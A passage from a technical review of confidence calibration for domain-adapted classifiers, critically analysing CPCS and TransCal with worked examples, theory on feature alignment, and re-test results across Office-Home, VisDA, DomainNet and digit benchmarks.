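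The failure from DSLR (the digital camera images) to Amazon probably has a simpler cause. Park and colleagues also report how much of each ECE comes from overconfident bins, which is enough to work out the average confidence. It was about 65% before calibration and 96% after source scaling, although accuracy was only 30%. The held-out source set contained 74 images. If the classifier was right on nearly all of them, the fit would have lowered the temperature and pushed confidence towards 100%. Weighting cannot fix this, because fitting to a held-out set without mistakes pushes confidence up whatever the weights are. The webcam set, with 119 held-out images, shows the same pattern.

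Alignment reduced the DSLR error to about 21%, but it lowered confidence too far. Average confidence fell to about 14%, less than half the accuracy, and was 17% with weighting added. Step 5 may explain the low confidence, because the new network gives the original classifier's class a low probability whenever the two predict different classes.

The second network might have improved the confidence even if its features had not been aligned, because disagreement between two networks is often a sign of a mistake. Training the second network without the domain classifier and using it in the same way would test this, but Park and colleagues did not make that comparison. Their results do not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that adapted networks are poorly calibrated, because Wang and colleagues measured each network's confidence in its own predictions.

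All ten runs used the same classifier and data, so the standard deviations reflect only randomness within CPCS. From SVHN to MNIST, weighting alone and alignment alone each had a standard deviation of about half a point, but the combination had one of 5.4 points. Park and colleagues attribute the spread to the unstable weights, probably because the domain classifier's training ended at a different solution each time. A user who runs CPCS once could easily get a result worse than alignment alone. From webcam to Amazon, for example, alignment alone was only 5.3 points worse on average, less than one standard deviation of the full method.

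### What alignment can break

Theorem 1 assumes covariate shift, but CPCS applies it to learned features, where the assumption can fail even if it holds for the original inputs. Several different inputs can share the same features $z$, and the label probabilities given $z$ are an average over those inputs. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write this average for the target as

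$$q(y\mid z)=\frac{\int_{x:\,\phi(x)=z}p(y\mid x)\,q(x)\,dx}{\int_{x:\,\phi(x)=z}q(x)\,dx}$$

where $\phi$ is the whole map from inputs to features. The source average uses $p(x)$ in place of $q(x)$, so the two can differ whenever the domains mix the inputs in different proportions. They are certain to agree if $\phi$ is invertible, but an invertible map cannot improve the overlap.

In the easy/hard example, alignment removes the information that weighting depends on. Suppose that easy inputs look the same in both domains, and that hard ones do too. Easy inputs make up 90% of the source and 40% of the target, so a feature can be equally common in both domains only if it is equally common among easy and hard inputs. Perfectly aligned features therefore contain no information about difficulty, and the weighted fit returns the source temperature. This leaves an error of 17.5 points, which weighting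 without alignment would have removed. The alignment was also unnecessary, since the largest weight without it was only 6.

The damage can be much worse when the domains do not overlap. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single input variable. The source is spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target is spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2. Predicting label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct in both domains. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both cover the interval from 0 to 1. The features then match perfectly, but label 1 lies above 1/2 in the source and below it in the target. Any classifier that uses these features is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier that is perfect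 on the source would be wrong on every target input, and calibrating it on the source would raise its confidence to 100% on all of them.

Johansson and colleagues show that even when better features than these exist, the data may give no reason to prefer them. In their example, the inputs are points in a square, and the label depends only on whether a point is in the upper or lower half. The source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. Vertical position alone is a perfectly aligned feature that predicts every label in both domains. Horizontal position is aligned just as well and also predicts every source label, but the same rule is always wrong on the target, and unlabelled target data cannot show which feature is the better one.

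These examples expose a gap in the usual justification for alignment. Zhao and colleagues prove that for a classifier $h$,

$$\varepsilon_q(h)\le\varepsilon_p(h)+d(p,q)+\min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_p|f_p-f_q|,\;\mathbb{E}_q|f_p-f_q|\bigr\}$$

where $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_q$ are the error rates on source and target, and $f_p$ and $f_q$ are the true label probabilities in the two domains. Alignment training reduces the first two terms. Covariate shift makes the third term zero for the original inputs, but not necessarily for the features, and in the one-variable example it rises to 1. Johansson and colleagues derive a similar bound that is closer to CPCS. It contains a weighted source error, a penalty for target features that are rare in the source, and a term for the information that the features lose. Nobody can estimate the last term without target labels, and Theorem 1 has no counterpart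 to it.

A difference in class frequencies makes some error unavoidable. Suppose that half of the source and 90% of the target belong to the positive class. With perfectly aligned features, a classifier predicts the positive class equally often in both domains, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Calibration suffers in the same way. If the average predicted probability of the positive class is 50% on the source, as it should be, it is also 50% on the target, where it should be 90%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers imperfect alignment:

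$$\varepsilon_p+\varepsilon_q\ge\tfrac12\bigl(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{features})\bigr)^2$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. It is loose, as they acknowledge. In the 50/90 example with perfect alignment, it guarantees only that the total error is at least about 7%.

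### Alignment in practice

These results show that alignment can fail, but not that it usually does. In one standard task, the source is MNIST and the target is MNIST-M, which shows the same digits over colour photographs. The two sets of images do not overlap, so weighting on pixels is impossible. Yet Johansson and colleagues report that earlier studies raised target accuracy from a little over 55% to more than 80% by aligning features. Training on target labels gives over 95%. This suggests that some features are similar in both domains and have nearly the same relation to the labels. The two domains also contain similar proportions of each digit, which favours alignment.

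Johansson and colleagues then removed one digit after another from the target. DANN's advantage on MNIST-M shrank until DANN did no better than training on the source alone. When the target was ordinary MNIST with digits missing, so that the source covered it completely, DANN became steadily worse as more digits were removed. They also kept DANN's features and refitted only the final predictor with target labels, which restored almost all of the accuracy. The features still distinguished the digits, but their relation to the labels was no longer the same in both domains. This case is dangerous for calibration because it can't be detected from labelled source data.

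Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers among MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits their theory, although other kinds of overfitting could produce the same curve. The stopping point therefore matters, but choosing it by target accuracy requires target labels.

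Alignment may help less when networks are pretrained. Jiao and colleagues compared methods on Office-Caltech, which has ten kinds of object in four domains, training on three domains and testing on the fourth. With networks trained from scratch, the average accuracy was 54.5% without adaptation and 55.9% with either DANN or CDAN, another adversarial method. With pretrained networks, it was 94% without adaptation, 92% with DANN and 91% with CDAN. Two of the test sets are very small, so these differences are well within the noise, but they show no clear benefit from adversarial alignment. A review, *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), reports that other approaches, such as training on the model's own confident target predictions, had overtaken plain adversarial alignment on most benchmarks.

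There are two main ways to repair alignment. One is to match the features within each class, which allows the class frequencies to differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) does this. The other is to loosen the requirement that the two feature distributions be equal. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) do this in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* and report better results on synthetic and real data. Johansson and colleagues similarly suggest penalising features only where the source has far fewer examples than the target.

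The second repair suits CPCS particularly well, because weighting can correct for unequal distributions as long as the density ratio is not too large. One could align the features just enough to bring the largest weights down to a tolerable size, then use the weights to correct for the remaining difference. The original CPCS does not limit alignment in this way. Park and colleagues stop the alignment early only if the domain classifier becomes too confident, which keeps training stable but does not prevent the features from becoming too similar.

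## TransCal: a flattened weight and two control variates

CPCS trains a new network for every target domain and uses that network's confidence. TransCal (transferable calibration) starts from a classifier already adapted to the target and fits only a temperature. Wang and colleagues designed it to correct the poor calibration they had found in adapted classifiers. Like weighted temperature scaling, it uses labelled source examples and estimated density ratios. But it minimises an estimate of the ECE instead of the log-loss, flattens the weights with an exponent that it fits along with the temperature, and adjusts the estimate with two control variates.

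### The procedure

1. Split the source data into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and train an adapted network on the training part and the unlabelled target data.
2. Freeze the network and compute its features for the source training, source validation and target examples.
3. Train a logistic regression $H$ to tell source training features from target features, repeating random examples from the smaller set so that both sets have the same size.
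4. Give each source validation example the weight $\hat w=(1-H)/H$, where $H$ is the estimated probability that the example comes from the source, and flatten it to $\tilde w=\hat w^{\lambda}$ with $0\le\lambda\le1$.
5. Find the $T$ and $\lambda$ that together minimise the estimated target ECE, adjusted by the control variates.
6. Divide the target logits by $T$.

The user sets only the number of bins by hand. The released code, thuml's *TransCal*, has separate scripts for training, features and calibration. It includes saved features for Office-Home, so users can run the calibration script alone.

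The logistic regression in step 3 is trained on the network's training images, so it may learn to recognise those images instead of the source domain. It would then give the validation images weights that are too large.

### ECE as the objective

Without the control variates, the objective is

$$\min_{T,\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\tilde w(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECE}}(x,y;T)\bigr]$$

Wang and colleagues justify it with the identity behind weighted temperature scaling, which does not hold for ECE as a whole because ECE is not an average over examples. The formula is compatible with at least three calculations, which give very different results. In the easy/hard example with exact weights, where the correct confidence is 0.74, they compare as follows:

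| What the weights multiply | Fitted confidence | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and confidence inside each bin | 0.74 | 0% |
| The ordinary accuracy–confidence gap of each bin | 0.915 | 17.5% |
| The gap of each single example | 1 | 26% |

The first calculation is the sensible one. If $r_i$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the confidence, it minimises

$$\sum_{m}\Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{i\in B_m}\tilde w_i\,(r_i-c_i)\Bigr|$$

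Inside each bin this is an average over examples, so the identity applies before the absolute value. The second calculation compares confidence with the unweighted source accuracy, so it returns the source temperature here. The third favours complete certainty whenever the classifier is right more than half the time, which would have ruined the published results. *IW-GAE* (2023), a later calibration method, supports the first reading by describing TransCal's objective as the ECE on the importance-weighted source validation set. The equations alone do not settle which reading is correct, so anyone who reimplements the method should follow the calibration script in thuml's release.

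Even the first calculation is a biased estimate of the target ECE, although Wang and colleagues say exact weights would make it unbiased. Sampling noise pushes any binned ECE up, and uneven weights increase the noise.

They chose ECE because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy and the log-loss can put too much emphasis on very small probabilities. Neither objection is strong here. The sharpness part of the Brier score barely changes when only the temperature varies, and the oracle, which minimises the log-loss, still reaches an ECE of about 6% on Office-Home, lower than TransCal's average there. The lack of target labels is a much bigger obstacle than the choice of loss.

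ECE is also harder to minimise. The weighted log-loss is convex in $1/T$, but ECE can jump when a prediction moves from one bin to another, and it can have several local minima. Wang and colleagues used a general-purpose SciPy optimiser, so its starting point may affect the result.

### Fitting the exponent together with the temperature

Flattening the weights with $\lambda$ does not lower the $M$ of the true weights, although Wang and colleagues say it reduces bias by lowering $M$ in the $(M+1)^4$ bound. Flattening exact weights also increases the other factor in the bound, the error of the domain classifier. In the easy/hard example, $\lambda=0.5$ raises the mean squared error of the weights from 0 to 1.3.

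A second gap in the argument is that Wang and colleagues drop the average squared calibration error from the bound. They treat it as constant because the network is fixed, but it still varies with $T$, which they are fitting. One conference reviewer also questioned the word "bias", pointing out that controlling $M$ may add bias even if it reduces the overall error.

Flattening can still help when the domain classifier is overconfident, and it probably was here. Wang and colleagues show weights of up to about 300 when adapting from product pictures to art. Adaptation had already pushed the two feature distributions together, so a true ratio of 300 would be surprising. A fitted $\lambda$ of 0.53 reduced the largest weight to about 20. A $\lambda$ of 0.67 reduced the largest weight from about 40 to about 12 when adapting from art to real-world photographs.

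TransCal's joint fit cannot reliably find the right amount of flattening, because it selects the $\lambda$ that minimizes the estimated error, and $\lambda$ also changes how that error is estimated. The estimate can therefore be small without being accurate. Sugiyama and colleagues also used an exponent on the density ratio, but they chose it by cross-validation with the full weights, so the exponent could not alter the criterion used to select it.

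In the easy/hard example, all predictions have the same confidence, so for every $\lambda$ some temperature brings the estimated ECE to zero. The fitted confidences of 0.74, 0.85 and 0.915 for $\lambda$ = 1, 0.5 and 0 therefore all have zero estimated ECE, and minimising it cannot identify the correct one.

If the confidences differ, the fit can select the wrong $\lambda$. Suppose the logit margin is 4 on easy inputs and 3 on hard ones, with accuracies of 95% and 60% as before, and each group has its own bin. No single temperature calibrates both groups. The target ECE is lowest at $T=7.4$, which calibrates the hard inputs and leaves an error of 12.7%. With $\lambda=1$ and exact weights, minimising the objective gives this temperature and the correct error. With $\lambda=0$, hard inputs make up only 10% of the total weight, so the minimum moves to $T=1.36$, which calibrates the easy inputs,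 and the estimated error falls to 3.0%. The joint fit therefore selects $\lambda=0$ and discards the weights, although the true target ECE at that temperature is 18.1%.

The size of the flattened weights causes a further distortion. If the original weights average 1, the flattened ones average less than 1 for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, unless all the weights are equal. In the easy/hard example the average is 0.845 at $\lambda=0.5$, so every gap in the objective shrinks by 15.5% even if calibration has not improved. When the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with variance $s^2$, the average is

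$$\mathbb{E}_p[w^{\lambda}]=e^{-\lambda(1-\lambda)s^2/2}$$

This is lowest at $\lambda=0.5$ for every $s$, and with $s=2$ it falls to 0.61. The two published values of $\lambda$, 0.53 and 0.67, are fairly close to 0.5, as one would expect if smaller weights determined the choice, but two values are weak evidence. Dividing the weights by their average would remove this distortion but would not fix the other two problems. Calibrating the domain classifier on held-out inputs would avoid all three, because it chooses the exponent using domain labels.

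### The two control variates

TransCal's first control variate is the flattened weight, with an assumed average of 1. The second is the correctness $r$ of the source predictions, with an assumed average $c$ equal to the classifier's confidence. The two corrections are

$$u^*=u-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,\tilde w)}{\operatorname{Var}[\tilde w]}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i\tilde w_i-1\Bigr),\qquad u^{**}=u^*-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u^*,r)}{\operatorname{Var}[r]}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i r_i-c\Bigr)$$

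where $u$ is the estimated error. The covariances are taken across examples, so here too each example needs a value of its own, which ECE does not provide. The corrections do make sense for the weighted error rate, from which one can calculate the accuracy to compare with confidence.

The first assumed average is wrong after flattening, but this error can bring the estimate closer to the truth. In the easy/hard example, the target error rate is 26%. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a very large sample, the flattened weights give an estimate of 12.8%, and dividing by their average raises it to 15.1%. The control variate raises the estimate to 21.0%, because it corrects for the low average weight as if it were due to sampling error. The improvement doesn't come from lower variance, since the same shift occurs with unlimited data, and the shift is not guaranteed to always go in the right direction.

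The second correction is riskier. Wang and colleagues set the average of $r$ to $c$ because accuracy equals confidence in a model that is perfectly calibrated on the source, but their algorithm never calibrates the model on the source. Before calibration, the classifier in the easy/hard example has a confidence of 0.982 and a source accuracy of 0.915. With exact weights, the second correction would treat this difference as a chance excess of mistakes in the sample and lower the estimated target error rate from 26% to 12%.

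Calibrating the model first on the same source examples would not help much, because confidence would then roughly equal accuracy in the sample and the correction would be close to zero. The correction works as intended only if $c$ is the source accuracy measured on a separate, larger labelled set. With 1,000 validation labels and exact weights, it would then reduce the standard error of the estimated error rate from 3.0 to 2.3 percentage points.

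A wrong value of $c$ can also make the corrected estimate negative, which is impossible for a real calibration error. An optimiser that minimises the estimate would then select the temperature where it is most negative.

With optimal coefficients, applying both corrections at once ("in parallel") never gives a higher variance than applying them one after the other, because the parallel version allows any pair of coefficients, including the serial pair. In the easy/hard example, the standard error is 2.2 points for the parallel version and 2.3 for the serial one. Wang and colleagues use the serial version because, they argue, the parallel one might not reduce the variance. That is mistaken for optimal coefficients, but the serial version could still do better in practice when the coefficients are estimated from a small sample.

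### Results

The networks for the image tasks were 50-layer models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wang and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and measured ECE with 15 bins. The table gives ECE in percent and the recovered shares. The shares are calculated from the individual tasks, so they can differ by a point from shares calculated from the rounded averages.

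| Data and adapted network | Before | Source scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle | Share, source | Share, CPCS | Share, TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, 12 tasks, CDAN | 27.9 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 45% | 31% | 57% |
| Office-Home, 12 tasks, MDD | 23.0 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 6.0 | 28% | 24% | 55% |
| Office-Home, 12 tasks, MCD | 28.8 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 | 33% | 31% | 67% |
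| Simulated to real images (VisDA), MDD | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 6% | 0% | 62% |
| Simulated to real images (VisDA), MCD | 25.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 10% | 12% | 75% |
| Photographs to sketches, MDD | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 33% | 37% | 77% |
| Photographs to sketches, MCD | 18.3 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 36% | 37% | 55% |
| Product reviews, 12 tasks | 16.7 | 9.2 | – | 5.9 | 2.2 | 52% | – | 75% |

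TransCal removed more than half of the removable error in every row. Its lead over source scaling is largest on VisDA, where source scaling barely helped. TransCal beat source scaling on 29 of the 36 combinations of Office-Home task and network, tied on three and lost on four. All four losses were with CDAN.

The CDAN averages in Wang and colleagues' main text are more favorable. They cover nine tasks and give an ECE of 26.8% before calibration, 16.8% for source scaling, 13.5% for TransCal and 6.2% for the oracle, so source scaling would close 49% of the gap between no calibration and the oracle, and TransCal 65%. A comparison with their appendix shows that the last three entries in the rows for source scaling, TransCal and the oracle are misplaced. The entries under "real world to art" and "real world to clip art" belong one column to the right, and the final entry matches the average over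 all 12 tasks.

The nine tasks also exclude the three that start from product pictures. With CDAN, TransCal did worse on those three than source scaling, with an ECE of 24.3% against 23.3%. From product pictures to clip art, it lowered the ECE only from 42.1% to 40.4%, while source scaling reached 32.9%. Wang and colleagues expect TransCal to struggle when the domains remain far apart after adaptation, or when either dataset is too small for good weights. They also leave open how well it works under label shift.

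On the product reviews, TransCal did best where source scaling was already good. Source scaling increased the error on the four transfers from household goods to books or DVDs. TransCal reduced the error on these, but recovered only 21% to 41%. On the other eight transfers it recovered 89%, compared with 80% for source scaling.

TransCal minimises an estimate of the measure used to score it, which could give it an unfair advantage over methods that minimise something else. But it also did well on log-loss and the Brier score. Over the six Office-Home tasks that start from art or clip art, it removed 90% of the removable log-loss with MDD and 93% with MCD, while source scaling removed 56% and 80%. For the Brier score, the figures were 82% and 87% for TransCal and 45% and 64% for source scaling.

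The comparison with CPCS is less informative. Wang and colleagues gave every baseline the features of the adapted network. Their version of CPCS may therefore be closer to weighted temperature scaling with a squared-error loss than to Park and colleagues' full procedure, in which a second network supplies the confidence.

They also tested more flexible calibrators on source data. On the same six tasks with CDAN, matrix scaling raised the average ECE from 27.6% to 29.8%. Vector scaling, which fits a separate scale for each class, lowered it to 19%, source temperature scaling to 16.4% and TransCal to 13.2%. One reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that matrix and vector scaling overfit without a penalty on large parameters, and can beat temperature scaling with one. The reviewer also criticised the focus on the top prediction's confidence, which gives little information about the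 probabilities of the other classes. The summary of the reviews called TransCal effective "in the setting of the paper".

### What each part contributes

With CDAN on all 12 Office-Home tasks, TransCal's average ECE was 15.6%. Without the exponent it was 16.9%, and without the control variates it was 20.0%, worse than the 18.1% of source scaling. The main text gives the three TransCal averages as 13.5%, 14.5% and 18.6%, but those include the misplaced entries. With this network, the control variates therefore reduced the average error more than the exponent did, and removing the exponent lowered the error on five of the 12 tasks.

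The other two networks, MDD and MCD, show the opposite order on the six tasks that start from product pictures or real-world photographs. With MDD, the ECE was 15.8% for the full method, 18.2% without control variates and 19.1% without the exponent. With MCD, it was 14.3%, 15.4% and 16.8%. The exponent's effect varied widely, though. From product pictures to clip art with MCD, removing it cut the ECE from 27.7% to 13.7%.

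Wang and colleagues also used MDD to compare versions of the control variates on five tasks: three from Office-Home, one with the sketches and one from VisDA. The standard deviations are for target ECE across repeated runs.

| Control variates | Average ECE (%) | Average standard deviation (points) | ECE from art to clip art (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 3.7 | 20.9 ± 4.68 |
| Weight only | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.9 ± 4.45 |
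| Correctness only | 10.8 | 2.2 | 13.8 ± 4.32 |
| Both, parallel | 10.9 | 2.5 | 13.6 ± 4.43 |
| Both, serial | 10.8 | 1.5 | 13.5 ± 3.51 |

The serial version gave the most consistent results, which matters to a user who runs the method once, but its average ECE was no better than with correctness alone. Most of the drop in average ECE came from one task, art to clip art, where adding the weight as a control variate lowered the error by seven points but left the standard deviation almost unchanged. Lower variance is unlikely to explain that pattern. A systematic shift in the fitted temperature fits it better, such as the shift that occurs when the correction compensates for flattened weights that average less than 1. Wang and colleagues did not test flattened weights divided by their average, which would have separated the two explanations. They also did not report a version with neither the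 exponent nor the control variates, so the benefit of minimising ECE instead of the log-loss is unknown.

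## Re-tests, and what happens when the domains barely overlap

Weighting changes how much each source example counts, but it cannot add kinds of examples that the source lacks. Later studies often found TransCal worse than source scaling, and sometimes worse than no calibration.

### Inputs that the source lacks

Suppose the target in the easy/hard example consists of 30% easy inputs, 30% hard inputs and 40% unfamiliar inputs, a kind that never occurs in the source. The classifier is right on 30% of the unfamiliar inputs, but its logit margin is still 4 on all of them. The exact weights are 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 for easy source examples and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for hard ones. The accuracy they imply and the true target accuracy are

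$$\frac{0.3\times0.95+0.3\times0.60}{0.6}=0.775,\qquad 0.3\times0.95+0.3\times0.60+0.4\times0.30=0.585$$

The target ECE is 39.7% before calibration. The possible fits compare as follows:

| Temperature fitted on | T | Confidence | Target ECE | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, equal weights | 1.68 | 0.915 | 33.0% | 17% |
| Source, exact weights | 3.23 | 0.775 | 19.0% | 52% |
| Target labels (oracle) | 11.7 | 0.585 | 0% | 100% |

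Weighting still helps, because it corrects the mix of easy and hard inputs. But it leaves an error of 19 points, which no number of source labels would reveal. The source data are compatible with any accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs, so the target accuracy could be anywhere from 0.465 to 0.865.

A very small overlap is hardly better. If unfamiliar inputs made up 0.1% of the source, each would have a weight of 400, and a sample of 1,000 source labels would often contain none of them. In a sample with exactly one, that example would carry 40% of the total weight, so the weighted accuracy would be about 0.865 if the classifier got it right and 0.465 if it got it wrong. Clipping the weights at 10 would remove this instability, but only by returning the estimate to between 0.76 and 0.78.

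Feature alignment can hide the problem, for example by making unfamiliar inputs look like hard ones. The target then appears to be 70% hard, and the weights become 0.33 for easy inputs and 7 for hard ones. The weighted accuracy of 0.705 is still 12 points too high, but the features now overlap and the weights average 1 over the source, as they should, so neither reveals the error.

### Office-Home, measured three times

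Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, ran CPCS and TransCal with Wang and colleagues' code. They tested three adapted networks: DANN, and variants of DANN and CDAN marked "+E", which give confident examples more weight during alignment. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, tested both methods on networks from many adaptation methods, including CDAN. All three studies therefore have results for CDAN or its variant on the same nine Office-Home tasks. The averages below are calculated from the individual tasks:

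| Study and source domain | ECE before (%) | Source scaling | TransCal | Oracle | Share, source | Share, TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, art or clip art (six tasks) | 27.6 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 54% | 69% |
| Penso and Goldberger, same six tasks | 30.4 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 64% | 56% |
| Hu and colleagues, same six tasks | 14.8 | 5.9 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 72% | 29% |
| Wang and colleagues, product pictures (three tasks) | 31.3 | 23.3 | 24.3 | 6.3 | 32% | 28% |
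| Penso and Goldberger, same three tasks | 33.2 | 21.7 | 33.6 | 5.1 | 41% | −1% |
| Hu and colleagues, same three tasks | 14.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 3.1 | 20% | 18% |

On the six tasks that start from art or clip art, TransCal beat source scaling in the original study but lost to it in both later ones. On the three tasks that start from product pictures, it lost in all three studies, though by very little in two of them.

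One difference between the studies is that Penso and Goldberger used adaptive ECE both to fit temperatures and to measure the results, while Wang and colleagues reported ordinary ECE. The choice of measure does not explain the reversal, because TransCal also did worse on ordinary ECE, which Penso and Goldberger report for the CDAN variant. Averaged over the nine tasks, ordinary ECE was 22.1% for TransCal and 16.8% for source scaling. The log-loss was 2.70 and 2.18, respectively. Fitting by adaptive ECE may have made source scaling a stronger baseline, but that would not explain why TransCal's own error rose.

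The networks are a more likely cause. Hu and colleagues' CDAN networks had about half the uncalibrated error of Wang and colleagues', even though the adaptation method and images were the same. Penso and Goldberger's networks were closer to the originals, with an uncalibrated error only two or three points higher. If differences of this size can reverse the ranking, TransCal's original advantage was fragile.

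TransCal did even worse on Penso and Goldberger's other two networks. Across the three networks and nine tasks, it beat source scaling in two of the 27 combinations, compared with 29 of 36 in the original study.

### The fitted temperatures

Penso and Goldberger also report the temperatures for the CDAN variant. Averaged over the three tasks from each source domain, they were:

| Source domain | Source scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle |
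|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.90 |
| Clip art | 1.94 | 1.83 | 1.62 | 2.65 |
| Product pictures | 1.68 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 3.03 |

Source scaling, CPCS and TransCal all fitted temperatures below the oracle's on every task. With product pictures as the source, TransCal's temperatures were 1.03, 0.96 and 0.95, while the oracle's ranged from 2.24 to 3.49. A temperature of 1 leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so TransCal's error on these tasks is almost the same as the uncalibrated error.

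CPCS did worse still on two tasks, art to clip art and product pictures to clip art. Its temperatures of 0.57 and 0.50 made overconfident networks even more confident. The calibration error rose from 42.6% to 49.8% on one task and from 40.5% to 49.2% on the other.

TransCal had a lower error than source scaling on only two of the nine tasks, the same two on which its temperature was higher. CPCS shows the same pattern. When every method sets the temperature too low, the one with the highest temperature has the lowest error, and that was usually source scaling.

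It isn't clear why TransCal's temperatures ended up near 1 for product pictures. The optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum close to its starting point, or the second control variate may have distorted the estimate. The same failure may appear in Wang and colleagues' own results, where TransCal barely lowered the error from product pictures to clip art.

One comparison suggests that the temperatures and errors do not come from a single run. In the shift from clip art to art, source scaling and CPCS have temperatures of 2.06 and 2.05 but errors of 13.9% and 18.5%. Such a small difference in temperature could not change one network's error by almost five points.

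### Other datasets

The re-tests also covered Office-31, VisDA and DomainNet, a large collection of images in styles such as photographs, paintings and sketches. In the partial version of Office-Home, some of the source classes are missing from the target. The table gives average errors in percent. Penso and Goldberger's figures are adaptive ECE, and Hu and colleagues' are ordinary ECE:

| Study and data | Before | Source scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle | Share, source | Share, CPCS | Share, TransCal |
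|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, three networks | 28.4 | 15.3 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 3.5 | 53% | 21% | 11% |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-31, three networks | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 2.7 | 14% | −17% | −15% |
| Penso and Goldberger, VisDA, three networks | 31.6 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 38.7 | 2.0 | 30% | 28% | −24% |
| Penso and Goldberger, DomainNet, two DANN networks | 16.2 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 40% | 34% | −56% |
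| Hu and colleagues, Office-Home, six networks | 17.0 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 2.2 | 51% | 0% | 45% |
| Hu and colleagues, Office-31, six networks | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 2.5 | −3% | −43% | 53% |
| Hu and colleagues, VisDA, six networks | 16.2 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 23% | 15% | 59% |
| Hu and colleagues, DomainNet, six networks | 13.4 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 17.4 | 1.2 | 28% | 34% | −33% |
| Hu and colleagues, partial Office-Home, three networks | 14.8 | 11.1 | 19.2 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 34% | −39% | 26% |

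Two of Penso and Goldberger's printed numbers need correcting. They give source scaling an average calibration error of 34.3% on VisDA, but its three results average 22.9%, so source scaling reduced the error instead of increasing it. On Office-31, they give TransCal an error of 87% for DANN from webcam to Amazon pictures, which is almost certainly a mistake. The classifier was overconfident, with a calibration error of 23% before calibration, so it cannot be right more than 77% of the time, and changing its temperature could not plausibly produce an error of 87%. The table leaves out that combination for every method.

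CPCS did not clearly beat source scaling on any dataset in either study, and in four rows it was no better than leaving the network uncalibrated. However, both studies probably tested CPCS without the second network in Park and colleagues' full method, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Penso and Goldberger used the same code as Wang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues describe CPCS as weighted temperature scaling.

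TransCal's results vary far more. On VisDA, it removed 59% of the removable error in Hu and colleagues' study but increased the error in Penso and Goldberger's. The original results on VisDA were also good, so two of the three studies support it there. On DomainNet, TransCal made calibration much worse in both re-tests.

Hu and colleagues' DomainNet results show when this happens:

| Adaptation method | ECE before (%) | After TransCal (%) |
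|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | 8.9 | 23.1 |
| MCD | 9.1 | 22.6 |
| MCC | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| CDAN | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| SAFN | 16.8 | 10.8 |
| BNM | 25.6 | 5.9 |

The worse a network's calibration was to begin with, the better it was after TransCal. We would expect this if TransCal softened all six networks by a similar amount, regardless of how much correction each needed. In at least one case it clearly softened too much. With ATDOC, the calibration error on the transfer from paintings to photographs rose from 3.8% to 26.7%. The classifier was right 74.95% of the time, so even complete certainty would have given an error of only 25.05%, and the temperature must have been too high. On Office-Home, Penso and Goldberger found that TransCal's temperatures were too low, so no fixed correction to TransCal would repair both failures.

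TransCal did not help with a newer type of network either. Hu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on one transfer, from clip art to sketches. TransCal raised the calibration error from 11.5% to 23.4%, while CPCS lowered it to 5.5%.

The digit datasets are a case where the domains are very far apart. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, used two of MNIST, USPS and SVHN as the source and the third as the target. With SVHN's photographed house numbers as the target, the average calibration error over three networks was 70.3% before calibration, 68.9% with source scaling and 65.3% with TransCal. A method that used the target labels brought it below 1%. One network had an uncalibrated error of 80.8%, so its accuracy was at most about 19%, when guessing gives about 10%. Scanned handwriting contains few examples on which a digit classifier fails this badly, so reweighting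 it changes little.

### Accuracy at each level of similarity

To find the cause of these failures, Penso and Goldberger examined the transfer from art to clip art. They computed the domain classifier's weight for each held-out source image, sorted the images by weight, and divided them into five equal-sized groups. Weighting can correct for lower accuracy on the target only if accuracy is lower in the groups that most resemble the target, but all five groups had about the same accuracy.

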